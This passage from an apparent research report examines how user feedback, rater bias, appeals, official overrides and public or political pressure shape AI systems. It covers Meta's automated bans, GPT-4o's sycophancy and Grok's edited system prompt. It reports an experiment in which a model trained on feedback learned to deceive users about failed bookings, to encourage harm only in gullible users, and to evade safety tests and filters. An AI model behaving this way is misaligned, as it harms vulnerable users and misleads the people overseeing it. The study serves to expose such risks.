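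If a model wrongly accepts a false claim 5% of the time, and each new wording gives an independent chance, somebody who submits 50 versions has a 92% chance that at least one is accepted (1 − 0.95^50). Real attempts aren't independent, and a model that rejects a claim because of its content, as Grok did with the Holocaust requests, may reject every version. Grokipedia's log suggests that different wordings of a more borderline claim can get different answers. An operator could make rewording less effective by treating repeated requests about the same passage as one.

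In May 2026, hackers turned Meta's AI customer-service chatbot against 34,000 Instagram accounts, according to *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026). Constantin's brief description doesn't explain the method, so it isn't clear whether the hackers persuaded the chatbot, gave it hidden instructions or exploited an ordinary software flaw. When one system handles everybody's requests, a mistake can harm tens of thousands of accounts.

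### Appeals that nobody can win

A company can avoid all this by giving appellants no real chance to argue, and many of Meta's users believe it has done so. Many people Meta banned in 2025 and 2026 over accusations of child sexual exploitation say it also rejected their appeals, often very quickly. George Dixon, an IT analyst in New Jersey who lost his accounts over such an accusation and then lost his appeal, told CBS News he was afraid the police or the FBI would come to his door.

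Meta announced in March 2026 that it was shifting towards AI for bans and appeals. Some months later it laid off thousands of staff, including people who had done this work. Camille Hanson and her husband, who teach English online from Portugal, lost accounts with nearly a million followers for alleged fraud and deception. Meta turned down their appeal a week later and told them they couldn't request another review.

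After hackers took over her accounts, Athenia Rodney, who runs the organisation JuneteenthNY, lost them over alleged child exploitation material. She sent identity documents, complained to the Federal Trade Commission and wrote to Meta employees on LinkedIn, but got them back only when The New York Times intervened. Meta restored another user's account, banned it again days later over copyright and then restored it once more.

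Meta defends its new AI tools by saying they have a lower error rate and catch 10% more violations than its staff. Constantin reports that a spokesman also said older tools had banned the five accounts the Times asked about. These claims may be true, but the figures describe initial decisions and don't show how often appeals correct wrong ones, which is what matters to people Meta has already banned.

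Meta's Oversight Board issued its first decision on a banned account on June 4, 2026. The Board agreed with Meta's permanent removal of an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers, which had posted pictures of a journalist's face with a bullseye over it. The Board's call for public comments on the case drew more than 750 that met its terms, most of them from people describing their own bans. Many said that Meta had rejected their appeals within moments. The Oversight Board's *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026) treats these reports as anecdotal. They came from people with a grievance, some of whom may have broken the rules, so they can't show how often Meta is wrong.

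The Board's criticism, which doesn't depend on that number, is that an appeal isn't effective if the company puts the same decision through the same automated process with the same inputs. A system run that way will normally repeat its first mistake, however accurate it is on average. The Board wants users to be able to give written reasons and suggests tags for common exceptions, such as news reporting or satire. It also wants people to review borderline cases first. EU law already requires qualified staff to supervise decisions on complaints. The Board made no formal recommendations because the case was a pilot, so Meta doesn't have to respond to these suggestions as it would to formal recommendations.

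Written reasons would also give dishonest users a way to mislead the model. Users describe Meta's current process as accepting no new information, which makes it hard to manipulate with a false explanation. If a model read explanations, hackers and spammers could write them too, and they may get more practice than someone who appeals only once. The tags would reveal less about a case than free text, but they would be harder to exploit with clever wording. Neither tags nor free text would have helped Rodney much, because her case depended on evidence that hackers had controlled the accounts, which Meta was better placed than she was to find.

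Closing the ordinary route also affects users unequally. The journalist in the Board's case got the threats against her removed by complaining to Meta employees she knew, and Meta banned the account only after two rounds of internal review. The Board noted that a user without such connections would have had no recourse.

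## Measured bias in feedback and overrides when nobody is attacking

A feedback channel can skew a system even when everybody who uses it is honest. The people who respond may differ from the people who don't, and they may reward something the developer doesn't want. Researchers have measured such bias in users' ratings, paid raters' labels and officials' decisions to overrule a recommendation.

### OpenAI's flattering update

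OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT‑4o is the best-known case of honest ratings helping to make a commercial model sycophantic. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Later that week it blamed a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial alone.

Adding a reward signal from users' clicks can weaken the main signal's influence even though the main signal stays the same. Suppose, as a made-up example, that a flattering answer scores 1 point lower than a candid one on the main signal and 2 points higher on users' clicks. If clicks make up 10% of the total reward, the flattering answer scores 0.7 points lower overall (−0.9 + 0.2). If they make up 40%, it scores 0.2 points higher (−0.6 + 0.8), and training pushes the model towards flattery.

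None of OpenAI's launch tests measured sycophancy, although some of its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. The safety tests could block a launch, but they dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. The results of the stored tests of mathematics, coding and personality looked good. Some of the experts who tried the model by hand worried about its tone and style, but none flagged flattery. The remaining test was the trial on users, which a flattering model would be expected to pass.

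OpenAI monitored how people used the update for two days after its release, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation, to reduce the flattery quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The response was fast, but ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. User feedback had contributed to the problem, and it may also have helped OpenAI notice it, since it was among the signals the company monitored that weekend.

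The company promised to add sycophancy tests and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch even when its metrics are good. It also planned an optional testing phase in which users could comment before release. The volunteers may like new models more than most people do, so this phase could repeat part of the original mistake.

### How much raters reward agreement

Many researchers have blamed human ratings for flattery in general. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) tested this at Meta on three public sets of comparisons. The first, Anthropic's HH-RLHF, comes from crowdworkers who judged answers as if they had written the requests. The second is a sample of Chatbot Arena's votes. The third, Community Alignment, comes from raters in five countries and was designed to capture a range of values. An AI grader placed each answer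 on a scale from strong challenge to explicit agreement. It matched the majority of human labels 92% of the time in a check on 299 examples.

| Dataset | Preferred answer was more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

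Excluding ties, people preferred the more agreeable answer about 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in the third. In the standard reward-model formula, a 59% preference corresponds to a reward about 0.36 higher for the more agreeable answer. That difference is small, but training applies it to every answer.

Because agreeing with a correct claim isn't flattery, the researchers also separated the claims by whether they were valid. When a user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, the gap was +23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, +3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. When the stakes were high, Arena voters rewarded agreement more, while the crowdworkers rewarded it less. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference depends on who is asked and how. Arena voters are probably the closest to people clicking a thumbs-up, since both judge answers to their own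 questions. But the two answers in an Arena comparison usually come from different models, so some of the Arena gap may reflect other differences in quality.

Sycophancy also seems to start before a model learns from anyone's preferences. *Don't Blame The Preferences* tested three families of open models at each stage of training, using three measures of sycophancy. Models that had learned only from example answers already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they had after preference learning. Preference learning raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average.

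Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, found that the origin depends on the kind of sycophancy. They gave 13 versions of open models multiple-choice questions, with and without a claim such as "I think the answer is B", and compared the probabilities the models gave to each option. A model switches to the suggested answer only if

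push from the claim ≥ the model's original lead for its own answer.

A trained model may therefore change its answer less often because it was more confident to begin with, even if the user's claim influences it as much as before. By this measure, models that had only learned to predict text already deferred to users' claims, and they gave more weight to a professor than to somebody who admitted to being usually wrong. These models mostly kept their answers when a user simply objected, but every version with further training gave way more often.

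The two papers' results on objections conflict. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, the untrained models gave up correct answers 59% to 78% of the time, more often than the finished models. That paper's rebuttals could include arguments and citations, while the objection in Yao and colleagues' test expressed only doubt. Both papers suggest that removing biased ratings wouldn't remove sycophancy, but neither isolated the effect of training on a stream of clicks from users of a popular product. OpenAI's experience suggests that such clicks can bring out sycophancy that other parts of training had held back.

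### Training on users who are easy to please

Feedback from a small share of users can be enough to teach a model to behave badly towards people like them. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024, presented at ICLR 2025), Williams, Carroll and colleagues started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had trained to behave safely. Other AI models played the users and rated its replies. In each round, the researchers collected conversations, marked the especially good ones with a thumbs-up and the especially bad ones with a thumbs-down, and trained the model on them with KTO.

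The experiment used four kinds of conversation and began with users who all rewarded the wrong behavior. Some users wanted support for a harmful habit, and the model learned to encourage it. Others wanted to book a ticket but couldn't see that the booking tool had failed, and the model learned to tell them that it had worked. It also learned to leave out the drawbacks when people asked whether to try something dangerous, and to agree with extreme political views. These changes appeared within a few rounds.

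In the next experiment, the therapy-like conversations were more realistic because most users rewarded good advice. Even when only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognise them and gave harmful encouragement only to them. It recognised them from background information hinting that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Less explicit differences between the two groups also worked.

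It may seem odd that the other 98% didn't outvote them. They had no reason to, because they were rating different conversations. If the model can tell the groups apart, the total reward is

0.98 × (reward from most users) + 0.02 × (reward from susceptible users),

and the model can increase the second part without reducing the first. Hardt and colleagues' theory of rare signals works in the same way, except that here nobody planned the signal. Williams and colleagues point out that somebody could also do this deliberately, by giving feedback that trains the model to misbehave with users who have a particular profile.

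Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity missed the problem. When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored about the same as the original, presumably because the test questions didn't contain the cue. Adding safety examples to the training hardly reduced the harm, even when they made up 75% of the data. In the therapy-like conversations, these examples made the model look safer on the tests, but it continued to misbehave.

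The researchers also had another model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before each round of training, which helped in some cases. In the booking conversations, it stopped the model from lying about failed bookings, but the model learned to talk customers out of booking instead, which the filter didn't catch. In the therapy-like and political conversations, the filter caught most of the bad examples, but the model still became harmful by learning from the borderline ones that remained. Removing the worst answers is therefore not enough, because consistently preferring the slightly worse of two acceptable answers can also make a model worse.

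No real people took part in these experiments, and the researchers acknowledge that the simulated ratings don't represent most users. Training also continued until user satisfaction stopped rising, without the other reward signals a company would use. The results show what such ratings would teach a model, but they don't measure how many users give them. The results would be more worrying for a chatbot that remembers its users, because memory gives the model the information it needs to tell them apart. OpenAI noticed that memory sometimes made flattery worse, though it had no evidence that this happened broadly. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues put a matching user profile directly before a question, 14 models agreed inappropriately about 7 percentage points more often on average, without any new training.

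### Who the raters are

Companies also pay people to label content, and the labels depend partly on who those people are. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) had 641 Americans rate 15 posts and answer questions about their beliefs. More conservative raters found the anti-Black posts less offensive (a correlation of −0.37) and less racist (−0.44), so conservatism accounted for 14% and 19% of the variation in these ratings. The correlations were stronger for raters' scores on a scale of racist beliefs, at −0.51 and −0.57. Race mattered less. Black raters found these posts about a third of a standard deviation more offensive than white raters did, but the two groups didn't differ significantly on whether the posts were racist.

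Conservative raters also tended to find posts in African American English more toxic. A moderation system trained on their labels would therefore miss some attacks on Black people while removing more of what Black people write. Sap and colleagues found a similar pattern in Perspective API, a widely used toxicity detector whose scores for anti-Black posts agreed better with those of raters who scored high on the racism scale. This doesn't establish that biased raters caused the pattern, because the study's participants hadn't labelled the detector's training data.

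Later work supports a link between labels and raters' backgrounds, though it varies by label and dataset. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026) had crowdworkers label election posts and measured the link between their labels and their ideology using Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no association) to 1. The value was 0.27 for "speculation" and 0.17 for "hate speech". Conservatives tended to mark fewer posts as speculation and more as hate speech. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) found a link between disagreement about toxicity and raters' ethnicity in every dataset it tested except Sap and colleagues' own.

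Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, re-analysed four sets of labels for harmful language and found much less evidence that raters' traits affect their labels. Their main change was to account for each rater's personal tendency to rate high or low. One of the datasets has 13,036 labels from only 262 people, about 50 each. If an analysis treats those labels as independent, a few unusually strict older raters can look like strong evidence that older people are strict. Once the analysis accounted for individual tendencies, no trait such as age, gender or politics had a reliable overall effect in that dataset or in a second one.

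Combinations of traits still mattered. In the second dataset, older raters gave lower scores than younger ones among conservatives, but higher scores than younger ones among liberals. Hateful words in a post also raised older raters' scores more than younger raters'. These results are compatible with Sap and colleagues' findings, because a group that is more lenient about one kind of post and stricter about another can still give average scores overall. When Maurer and colleagues split the raters of a third dataset into two similar halves, only about half of the effects appeared in both, so a company shouldn't rely on a correction for bias estimated from one group of raters.

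Groups of raters can also differ widely even when raters broadly agree. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) found that differences between tweets accounted for 92% of the variation in labels for sexism. Yet the odds that a Black rater would call a tweet sexist were 5.5 times those of a white rater. The text determines the label in most cases, and the choice of raters probably matters most in the unclear ones, where a moderation system also needs the most guidance.

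Only a training experiment can show whether these differences affect a model's behavior. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to each rate five AI answers about gender-related subjects. They then trained seven models on equal numbers of ratings from different groups. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 5.0 percentage points better on emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives' ratings. On the same measure, models trained on White people's ratings scored 4.7 points better than those trained on Black people's ratings. Models trained on women's ratings scored 3.4 points better on toxicity than those trained on men's.

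These differences are modest, and what counts as "better" depends on who designed the measures. Raters within each group also disagreed a lot. How the researchers combined the ratings mattered more than who gave them. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than using the majority's verdict. A majority vote discards the minority's objections, even when the minority is 49%.

Some ratings may not express a real opinion. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) looked for people who rated inconsistently in two datasets used for preference learning. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. The inconsistent answers leaned in a particular direction, whereas pure noise would mostly cancel out. Dropping those raters could also introduce bias, since it could remove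 more people from some groups than from others.

### When officials overrule the system

Staff who override a recommendation have more training than most users and can usually look at the whole case. Their decisions can still bias a system that learns from them, or correct a bias it already has. The best evidence comes from child protection and the courts.

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline staff decide whether to investigate reports that a child is being neglected. Since August 2016 they have seen a score from 1 to 20 that predicts the risk of the child later being removed from home. For the highest scores the software recommends an investigation by default, but a supervisor can override it. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) compared the staff's decisions with what would have happened if the county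 had investigated every high-risk case and no others. The racial gap in investigation rates was 20 percentage points for the algorithm alone and 9 for staff using it.

The original identification numbers had sometimes mixed up several children, so the county then sent the researchers better data. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) repeated the calculations with it in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*.

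| Share of children investigated | Black | White | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm alone, original data | 71.0% | 51.0% | 20.0 |
| Staff with the tool, original data | 61.8% | 52.8% | 9.0 |
| Algorithm alone, corrected data | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |
| Staff with the tool, corrected data | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Staff before the tool, corrected data | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |

The main finding held in the corrected data, but the finding that the algorithm alone was more accurate than the staff did not. The algorithm's accuracy was 51.0% against the staff's 46.5% in the original data, and 48.4% against 50.4% in the corrected data. The researchers no longer think they can tell which is better. Accuracy is also hard to define here, because the score predicts removals from home and the decision to investigate affects whether a removal happens.

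Interviews with the staff suggest why they narrowed the gap. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), a GroupLens blog post by one of the researchers, describes a worker who looked at a family's criminal and medical records only for signs that the parents abused drugs. The worker thought a prison sentence from ten years earlier had nothing to do with the family's present situation. Staff also seem to notice bad scores. When a fault made the tool display wrong scores for a while, staff followed them less often, according to *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020). That study found no sign that staff accepted or rejected recommendations in a way that would add to earlier racial injustice.

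Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, object that Cheng and colleagues' comparison is purely theoretical, because the county never meant the tool to work without people. Using reports from 2010 to 2020, they compared staff decisions before and after the tool was introduced. Before the tool, staff were 11 percentage points more likely to investigate reports about Black children than reports about white children. The tool reduced this gap by 3.3 points. It also reduced the gap in removals from home by about 1.7 points, or roughly half.

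Their method assumes that the investigation rates for Black and white children would have followed similar trends without the tool, and the earlier years fit that assumption. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan also helped develop the tool, so they have an interest in the result. Stapleton and colleagues' corrected data show a much smaller improvement, from 7.8 points to 7.1, but those figures cover fewer years and don't adjust for other changes.

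The two main results are compatible. People made the algorithm's decisions less unequal, and it seems to have had the same effect on theirs. Most of the effect that Rittenhouse and colleagues found came from high-risk reports, where the default may have prompted staff to investigate white families they would previously have left alone. *Better Together?* (2025) supports the second result with a stronger design, a field experiment that randomized whether staff elsewhere could see a score. Access to the score reduced racial disparities among low-risk children. However, only about 4% of the children in that system were Black, compared with more than half of the reports in Allegheny.

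Kentucky's courts produced the opposite result. In June 2011 the state began to recommend that judges not demand money bail from defendants with low or moderate risk scores. Judges already had access to the scores, so *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024) could measure the effect of the recommendation separately. It used high-risk defendants as a comparison group because the recommendation didn't cover them. The recommendation made judges 17.5 percentage points more likely to waive money bail for white defendants, but only 9.4 points more likely for Black defendants. Black defendants were 9.3 points less likely than white defendants to avoid money bail, compared with 3.3 points if judges had followed every recommendation.

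Albright attributes the result mainly to differences between judges, since those who saw more Black defendants were less likely to respond to the recommendation. Such a gap can arise even if each judge treats similar defendants alike. Suppose one judge follows the advice 60% of the time and hears 950 white and 50 Black defendants, while another follows it 30% of the time and hears 600 white and 400 Black defendants. Even if neither considers race, 48% of the white defendants and 33% of the Black defendants benefit. Albright suggests that a recommendation protects judges from blame if a released defendant commits a crime, and that this protection may feel weaker in more racially mixed places.

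*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) studies felony sentencing in Virginia, where judges received a prediction of whether a defendant would reoffend. Judges gave longer sentences to defendants with higher scores and shorter ones to those with lower scores. According to Albright's summary of the findings, judges could also be more lenient to white defendants than to Black defendants with the same score. This is evidence that judges used the scores unequally, but it can't establish how unequal the sentences would have been if judges had followed the scores mechanically.

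Much of the apparent conflict between these studies comes from what they compare.

| Study | Comparison | Effect on the racial gap |
|---|---|---|
| Stapleton and colleagues, Allegheny | Staff with the tool against the tool alone | Staff made it smaller |
| Rittenhouse and colleagues, Allegheny | Staff with the tool against staff before it | The tool made it smaller |
| *Better Together?* | Staff with a score against staff without one | The score made it smaller among low-risk children |
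| Albright, Kentucky | Judges with a recommendation against judges without one | The recommendation made it larger |

Overrides also had different effects in the two places. Allegheny's default called for an investigation, which many families would want to avoid, so officials who overrode it could protect a family. Kentucky's advice called for leniency, so judges who ignored it withheld a benefit. A racial gap in overrides therefore doesn't by itself show whether the overrides are unfair, since that depends on what people are overriding and whether they have good reason to.

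A system retrained on overrides would inherit any pattern in them. In Allegheny, the system might learn to put less weight on old criminal records, which would probably narrow its racial gap. In Kentucky, the system might learn that judges in counties with many Black residents often reject leniency, and stop recommending it there. Staff changes could also affect what a system learns. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) found that senior hotline staff were far more likely than newer staff to order an investigation at the same score, and that newer staff followed the score more closely. If many senior staff retired, the override data would change even if the families did not.

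Outcomes don't fully show which overrides were right. Allegheny's hotline staff didn't find out what happened to the families they investigated or to those they turned away. The agency can see later reports and removals, but not what an investigation would have found in a family it left alone.

### Who appeals

People outside an organisation can't override its decisions, so they have to appeal, and some are much more likely to do so than others. Channels for reports and corrections give some idea of this imbalance. In Amsterdam, richer neighbourhoods report more rubbish, and on Grokipedia thirteen people made more than two-fifths of the human suggestions. The imbalance in appeals could be larger or smaller than in these cases. To measure it, an organisation would have to compare the people who appealed with those who had grounds to appeal and didn't. Companies rarely publish appeals broken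 down by income, race or education.

The effect of retraining a model on successful appeals is easier to work out. Suppose a lender's model wrongly counts career breaks against applicants. Among good applicants, 1,000 took parental leave and another 1,000 left work to care for a sick relative, and the model wrongly refuses 100 in each group. If 40% of the refused parents appeal but only 10% of the refused carers do, and 80% of appeals succeed, the lender corrects 32 mistakes for parents and 8 for carers.

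The lender then retrains the model on its corrected records, which still list the remaining 68 parents and 92 carers as correctly refused. If the new model reproduces the records exactly, it wrongly refuses 6.8% of the parents and 9.2% of the carers. After five such rounds, the error rates would fall to about 1.5% and 6.6%. The model treated the groups equally at first, but it would now make more than four times as many mistakes about carers as about parents, although every appeal was honest and the lender judged them all by the same standard.

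Both groups are still better off than at the start, which is a good reason to learn from appeals despite the imbalance. But an organisation with a fixed budget, such as a public benefits agency, would have to refuse other people to fund the extra approvals, and those who seldom appeal would be the least likely to get such refusals reversed. The organisation might not notice this if it measures accuracy against the same corrected records. Those records count a refusal as wrong only when somebody has appealed and won, so it will find almost no mistakes in either group.

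## Public campaigns, lawsuits and political pressure on AI companies

People who get no result from a company's forms and appeals can turn to the public, the courts or the government. This pressure is mostly open, so it rarely counts as manipulation. It can still lead to capture if a company changes a system for everyone to satisfy one group.

The evidence consists of company statements, court filings, government documents and news reports. These can show what people demanded, what the company did next and what reason it gave, but usually not whether the pressure caused the change, because AI companies revise their models frequently and have their own reasons to look responsive.

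### Gemini's images of people

In February 2024 Google added an image generator to its Gemini chatbot. The tool produced pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings but apparently refused to depict white people, according to Gizmodo (2024). Critics, including Elon Musk, called the company "woke", and Google soon stopped Gemini from making images of people (Morris, 2024, *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*).

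In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024), Google senior vice-president Prabhakar Raghavan attributed the image generator's failures to two mistakes. Google had tuned the generator to show a range of people, so that someone who asked for football players wouldn't get only one ethnicity, but it hadn't allowed for requests where a range made no sense. The model had also become more cautious than Google intended and was refusing harmless requests.

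Raghavan accepted the complaint about accuracy but still defended showing a range of people by default. Maginative's *Google Apologizes and Explains What Went Wrong with Gemini's Embarassing Image Generation* reports that some critics attributed the images to a "pro-diversity bias" in Google's culture, while others saw a good-faith mistake. The first group was in effect alleging that Google's own staff had captured the system. The images can't show which group was right, because a deliberate bias and a badly tested setting could produce the same pictures of Vikings.

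On accuracy, the protest looks like accountability working well, as the protests against Britain's A-level grading algorithm did. Anyone could check the pictures, and Google agreed they were wrong. But everybody lost the feature, including people who had no complaint. Allyn (2024) reported for NPR that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff the company would keep working on Gemini "for however long it takes".

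### The campaign for GPT-4o

The people who wanted GPT-4o back were defending a preference, which outsiders can't check the way they can check a picture of a Viking for accuracy. OpenAI restored the model for paying subscribers in August 2025. When it announced the model's final retirement in January 2026, OpenAI (2026) said it had brought the model back because "a subset" of subscribers wanted more time and liked its warmth, and that their feedback "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

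This is better evidence of influence than timing alone, because OpenAI itself named the cause. But it was writing to users it was about to disappoint, so it had a reason to tell them it had listened.

OpenAI justified the retirement by saying that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. If that figure counts free users, it makes the campaign look smaller than it was, because OpenAI had restored the model only for paying subscribers. If one user in twenty pays, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of subscribers. Even so, most subscribers evidently preferred another model or never changed the setting.

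On February 10, three days before the shutdown, #keep4o (2026), which calls itself a global coalition of users and developers, issued a press release accusing OpenAI of a "calculated breach of trust". It demanded that OpenAI restore access, publish GPT-4o's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and apologise, partly for moving users to other models without telling them. A petition, *Demand OpenAI Preserve Permanent Access to GPT-4o for Paid Subscribers*, argued that paying customers should choose which model they use. OpenAI went ahead with the shutdown but kept GPT-4o available to software developers.

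Campaigners also sent the justice departments of California and Delaware a report on users' reasons, *On the impact of removal, the failure of replacements* (2026). The most common reason, given in 4,951 posts (36%), was a trusted relationship with the model. In another 18%, users said they had tried replacements and found them inadequate. The posts are better evidence of the campaigners' motives than of the views of ChatGPT's users in general.

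The campaigners call this accountability. It could also be called capture, because a small group influenced the style of models that many millions of others use. That style also had known risks, since OpenAI had briefly made GPT-4o too flattering in April 2025. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) describes the model's style as people-pleasing.

OpenAI reduced the conflict by letting users set how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT is. This satisfies people who want warmth without imposing it on everyone else, as long as the default doesn't change too. The campaign also seems to have had little lasting control. It lost in February, and OpenAI withdrew GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on March 11, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

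### Robby Starbuck and Meta

Robby Starbuck, an American activist known for online campaigns against companies' diversity programmes, first complained about the accuracy of Meta's chatbot, Meta AI. On August 5, 2024, someone on X posted an answer in which the chatbot placed him at the Capitol riot of January 6, 2021. According to the legal complaint in *Starbuck v. Meta* (2025), he was in Tennessee that day and has never faced a criminal charge.

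Starbuck asked Meta AI what a company should do about such an error, then demanded that Meta take the steps it listed, including an apology, a correction, an investigation and compensation. He tagged Meta's executives on X, and his lawyer wrote to its legal department the same day. Meta's outside lawyer promised an investigation, but four days after the letter, someone replied from a Facebook support address that Meta did not understand "how we may be responsible for this content" and suggested contacting whoever had posted it.

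According to Starbuck, Meta later stopped Meta AI from using his name in written answers, but in April 2025 the voice version's answers still included a claim that he had pleaded guilty to disorderly conduct and a suggestion that the authorities consider taking away his parental rights. Meta didn't dispute the main point. After he sued, its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, apologised and called the situation "unacceptable", Fortune reported.

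Starbuck, who had asked for $5 million in damages, settled with Meta in August 2025. He became a consultant to Meta's product policy team to help reduce political bias and invented information in its AI, according to Fox Business' *Robby Starbuck, Meta settle lawsuit over AI chatbot defamation claim*. Meta wouldn't say whether it paid him or has other such advisers, Duffy reported for CNN in *Right-wing activist Robby Starbuck joins Meta as an AI advisor*.

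Starbuck presented the settlement as a way to fix the problem for everybody. LGBTQ+ groups criticised his appointment as an adviser on political bias, according to Attitude, a British gay magazine. Both views have some merit, because the settlement went well beyond the original complaint. Correcting false statements about Starbuck harms no one else, but his advice could affect what Meta AI tells its users about subjects on which he campaigns. Mark Zuckerberg had put the number of those users at a billion a month.

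Whether this amounts to capture depends on what Starbuck could decide, for how long, and whom else Meta consulted. The joint statement mentions only work "in the coming months". The private settlement produced no ruling or public list of changes, so outsiders have little to judge by.

It's also hard to say how much effect Starbuck's lawsuit had. Meta had already moved to the right that year by promoting Kaplan, a prominent Republican, adding an ally of President Trump to its board and dropping its outside fact-checkers. Trump's order on "woke AI" came a few weeks before the settlement. Meta might have altered its model's political answers without the lawsuit.

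Starbuck then sued Google over similar fabrications, including false claims of sexual assault. Delaware judge Meghan Adams let the case proceed in July 2026, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Conservative Commentator Robby Starbuck's Lawsuit Alleging Google AI Had Defamed Him* (2026). The dispute at this stage was whether other people had received the statements, which Google doesn't contend were true.

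Starbuck's evidence included an answer from Google's AI that it had given false statements about him to 2,843,917 users. Google objected that he was asking the court to believe a system he called unreliable. Adams ruled that the figure was at least possible, which is all Delaware requires at this stage, and noted that the AI might have answered "without being improperly manipulated by Starbuck". Whether he manipulated the answer will matter later in the case, because a plaintiff can keep rewording a prompt until a chatbot produces an answer that supports the claim. Google's own records would be much better evidence of the number of users.

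### The US government as a customer

On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government. It requires the language models that federal agencies buy to be truthful, to acknowledge uncertainty, and not to favour "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion), as quoted in Harper (2026), *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*.

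The White House budget director, Russell Vought, turned the order into purchasing rules in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). The rules repeat the ban on ideological dogmas without naming DEI. Suppliers must also give users a way to send them feedback about outputs that break the principles, and agencies must set up a process for their own staff to report such outputs.

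These reports could have large consequences because Vought told agencies to write the principles into contracts as conditions of payment, so that an agency can terminate the contract if a supplier refuses to correct a violation. The Pentagon's version, issued in October 2026, gives contractors 15 business days to answer a written notice about a disputed output, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*.

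A few determined employees could therefore cause a supplier a lot of trouble by reporting every answer they dislike. Vought let each agency decide how to check reports. The neutrality principle gives reviewers little to check reports against, because people disagree about which answers are ideological. A company that wants to keep its contracts may find it easier to make its model vaguer on disputed subjects, including for other customers who use the same model.

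The administration describes the policy as a way to increase public trust. Merve Hickok (2026), writing for Lawfare, credits the rules with promoting neutral AI but worries that they let suppliers evaluate themselves and require little scrutiny of existing contracts.

The strongest resistance was to a contract clause drafted by the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia objected to the draft, according to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026). Four civil liberties and technology groups also objected, naming the "unbiased AI principles" as a main concern in a joint letter.

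After two rounds of comments, GSA removed the term from most of the clause. Suppliers must now make "reasonable efforts" to have their models answer factually. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement scholar at George Washington University, responded "Hallelujah", as Will (2026) reported in *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought the shorter version left less room for "political weaponization", though an official could still try to coerce a supplier.

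The government gave up less than these reactions suggest. The clause lets the government test models for "unsolicited ideological content", a phrase that Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation said could mean very different things to different people. The government can also suspend a model at any time, whereas the June draft allowed suspension only until the supplier had fixed the problem, according to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*.

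In this case, at least, the sequence of events suggests that the criticism led to the change. Critics objected in writing, GSA removed much of the wording they had objected to, and it said it was responding to comments. The people affected also had a formal chance to be heard, unlike most Meta AI users.

The GSA clause also requires suppliers to disclose whether they have changed a model at a foreign government's request or to meet its requirements, according to MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*. Foreign buyers could reasonably ask suppliers whether they have changed a model for the US government.

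### Grok's instructions and Musk's "divisive facts"

The most direct way to change a chatbot's behavior is to edit the standing instructions in its system prompt. This requires no training, so one employee with access can change the behavior in ways that thousands of ratings might not.

xAI employees have apparently done this at least twice with Grok. In February 2025, Grok blocked results saying that Musk and Trump spread misinformation, and xAI's chief engineer blamed a former OpenAI employee (Nolan 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*).

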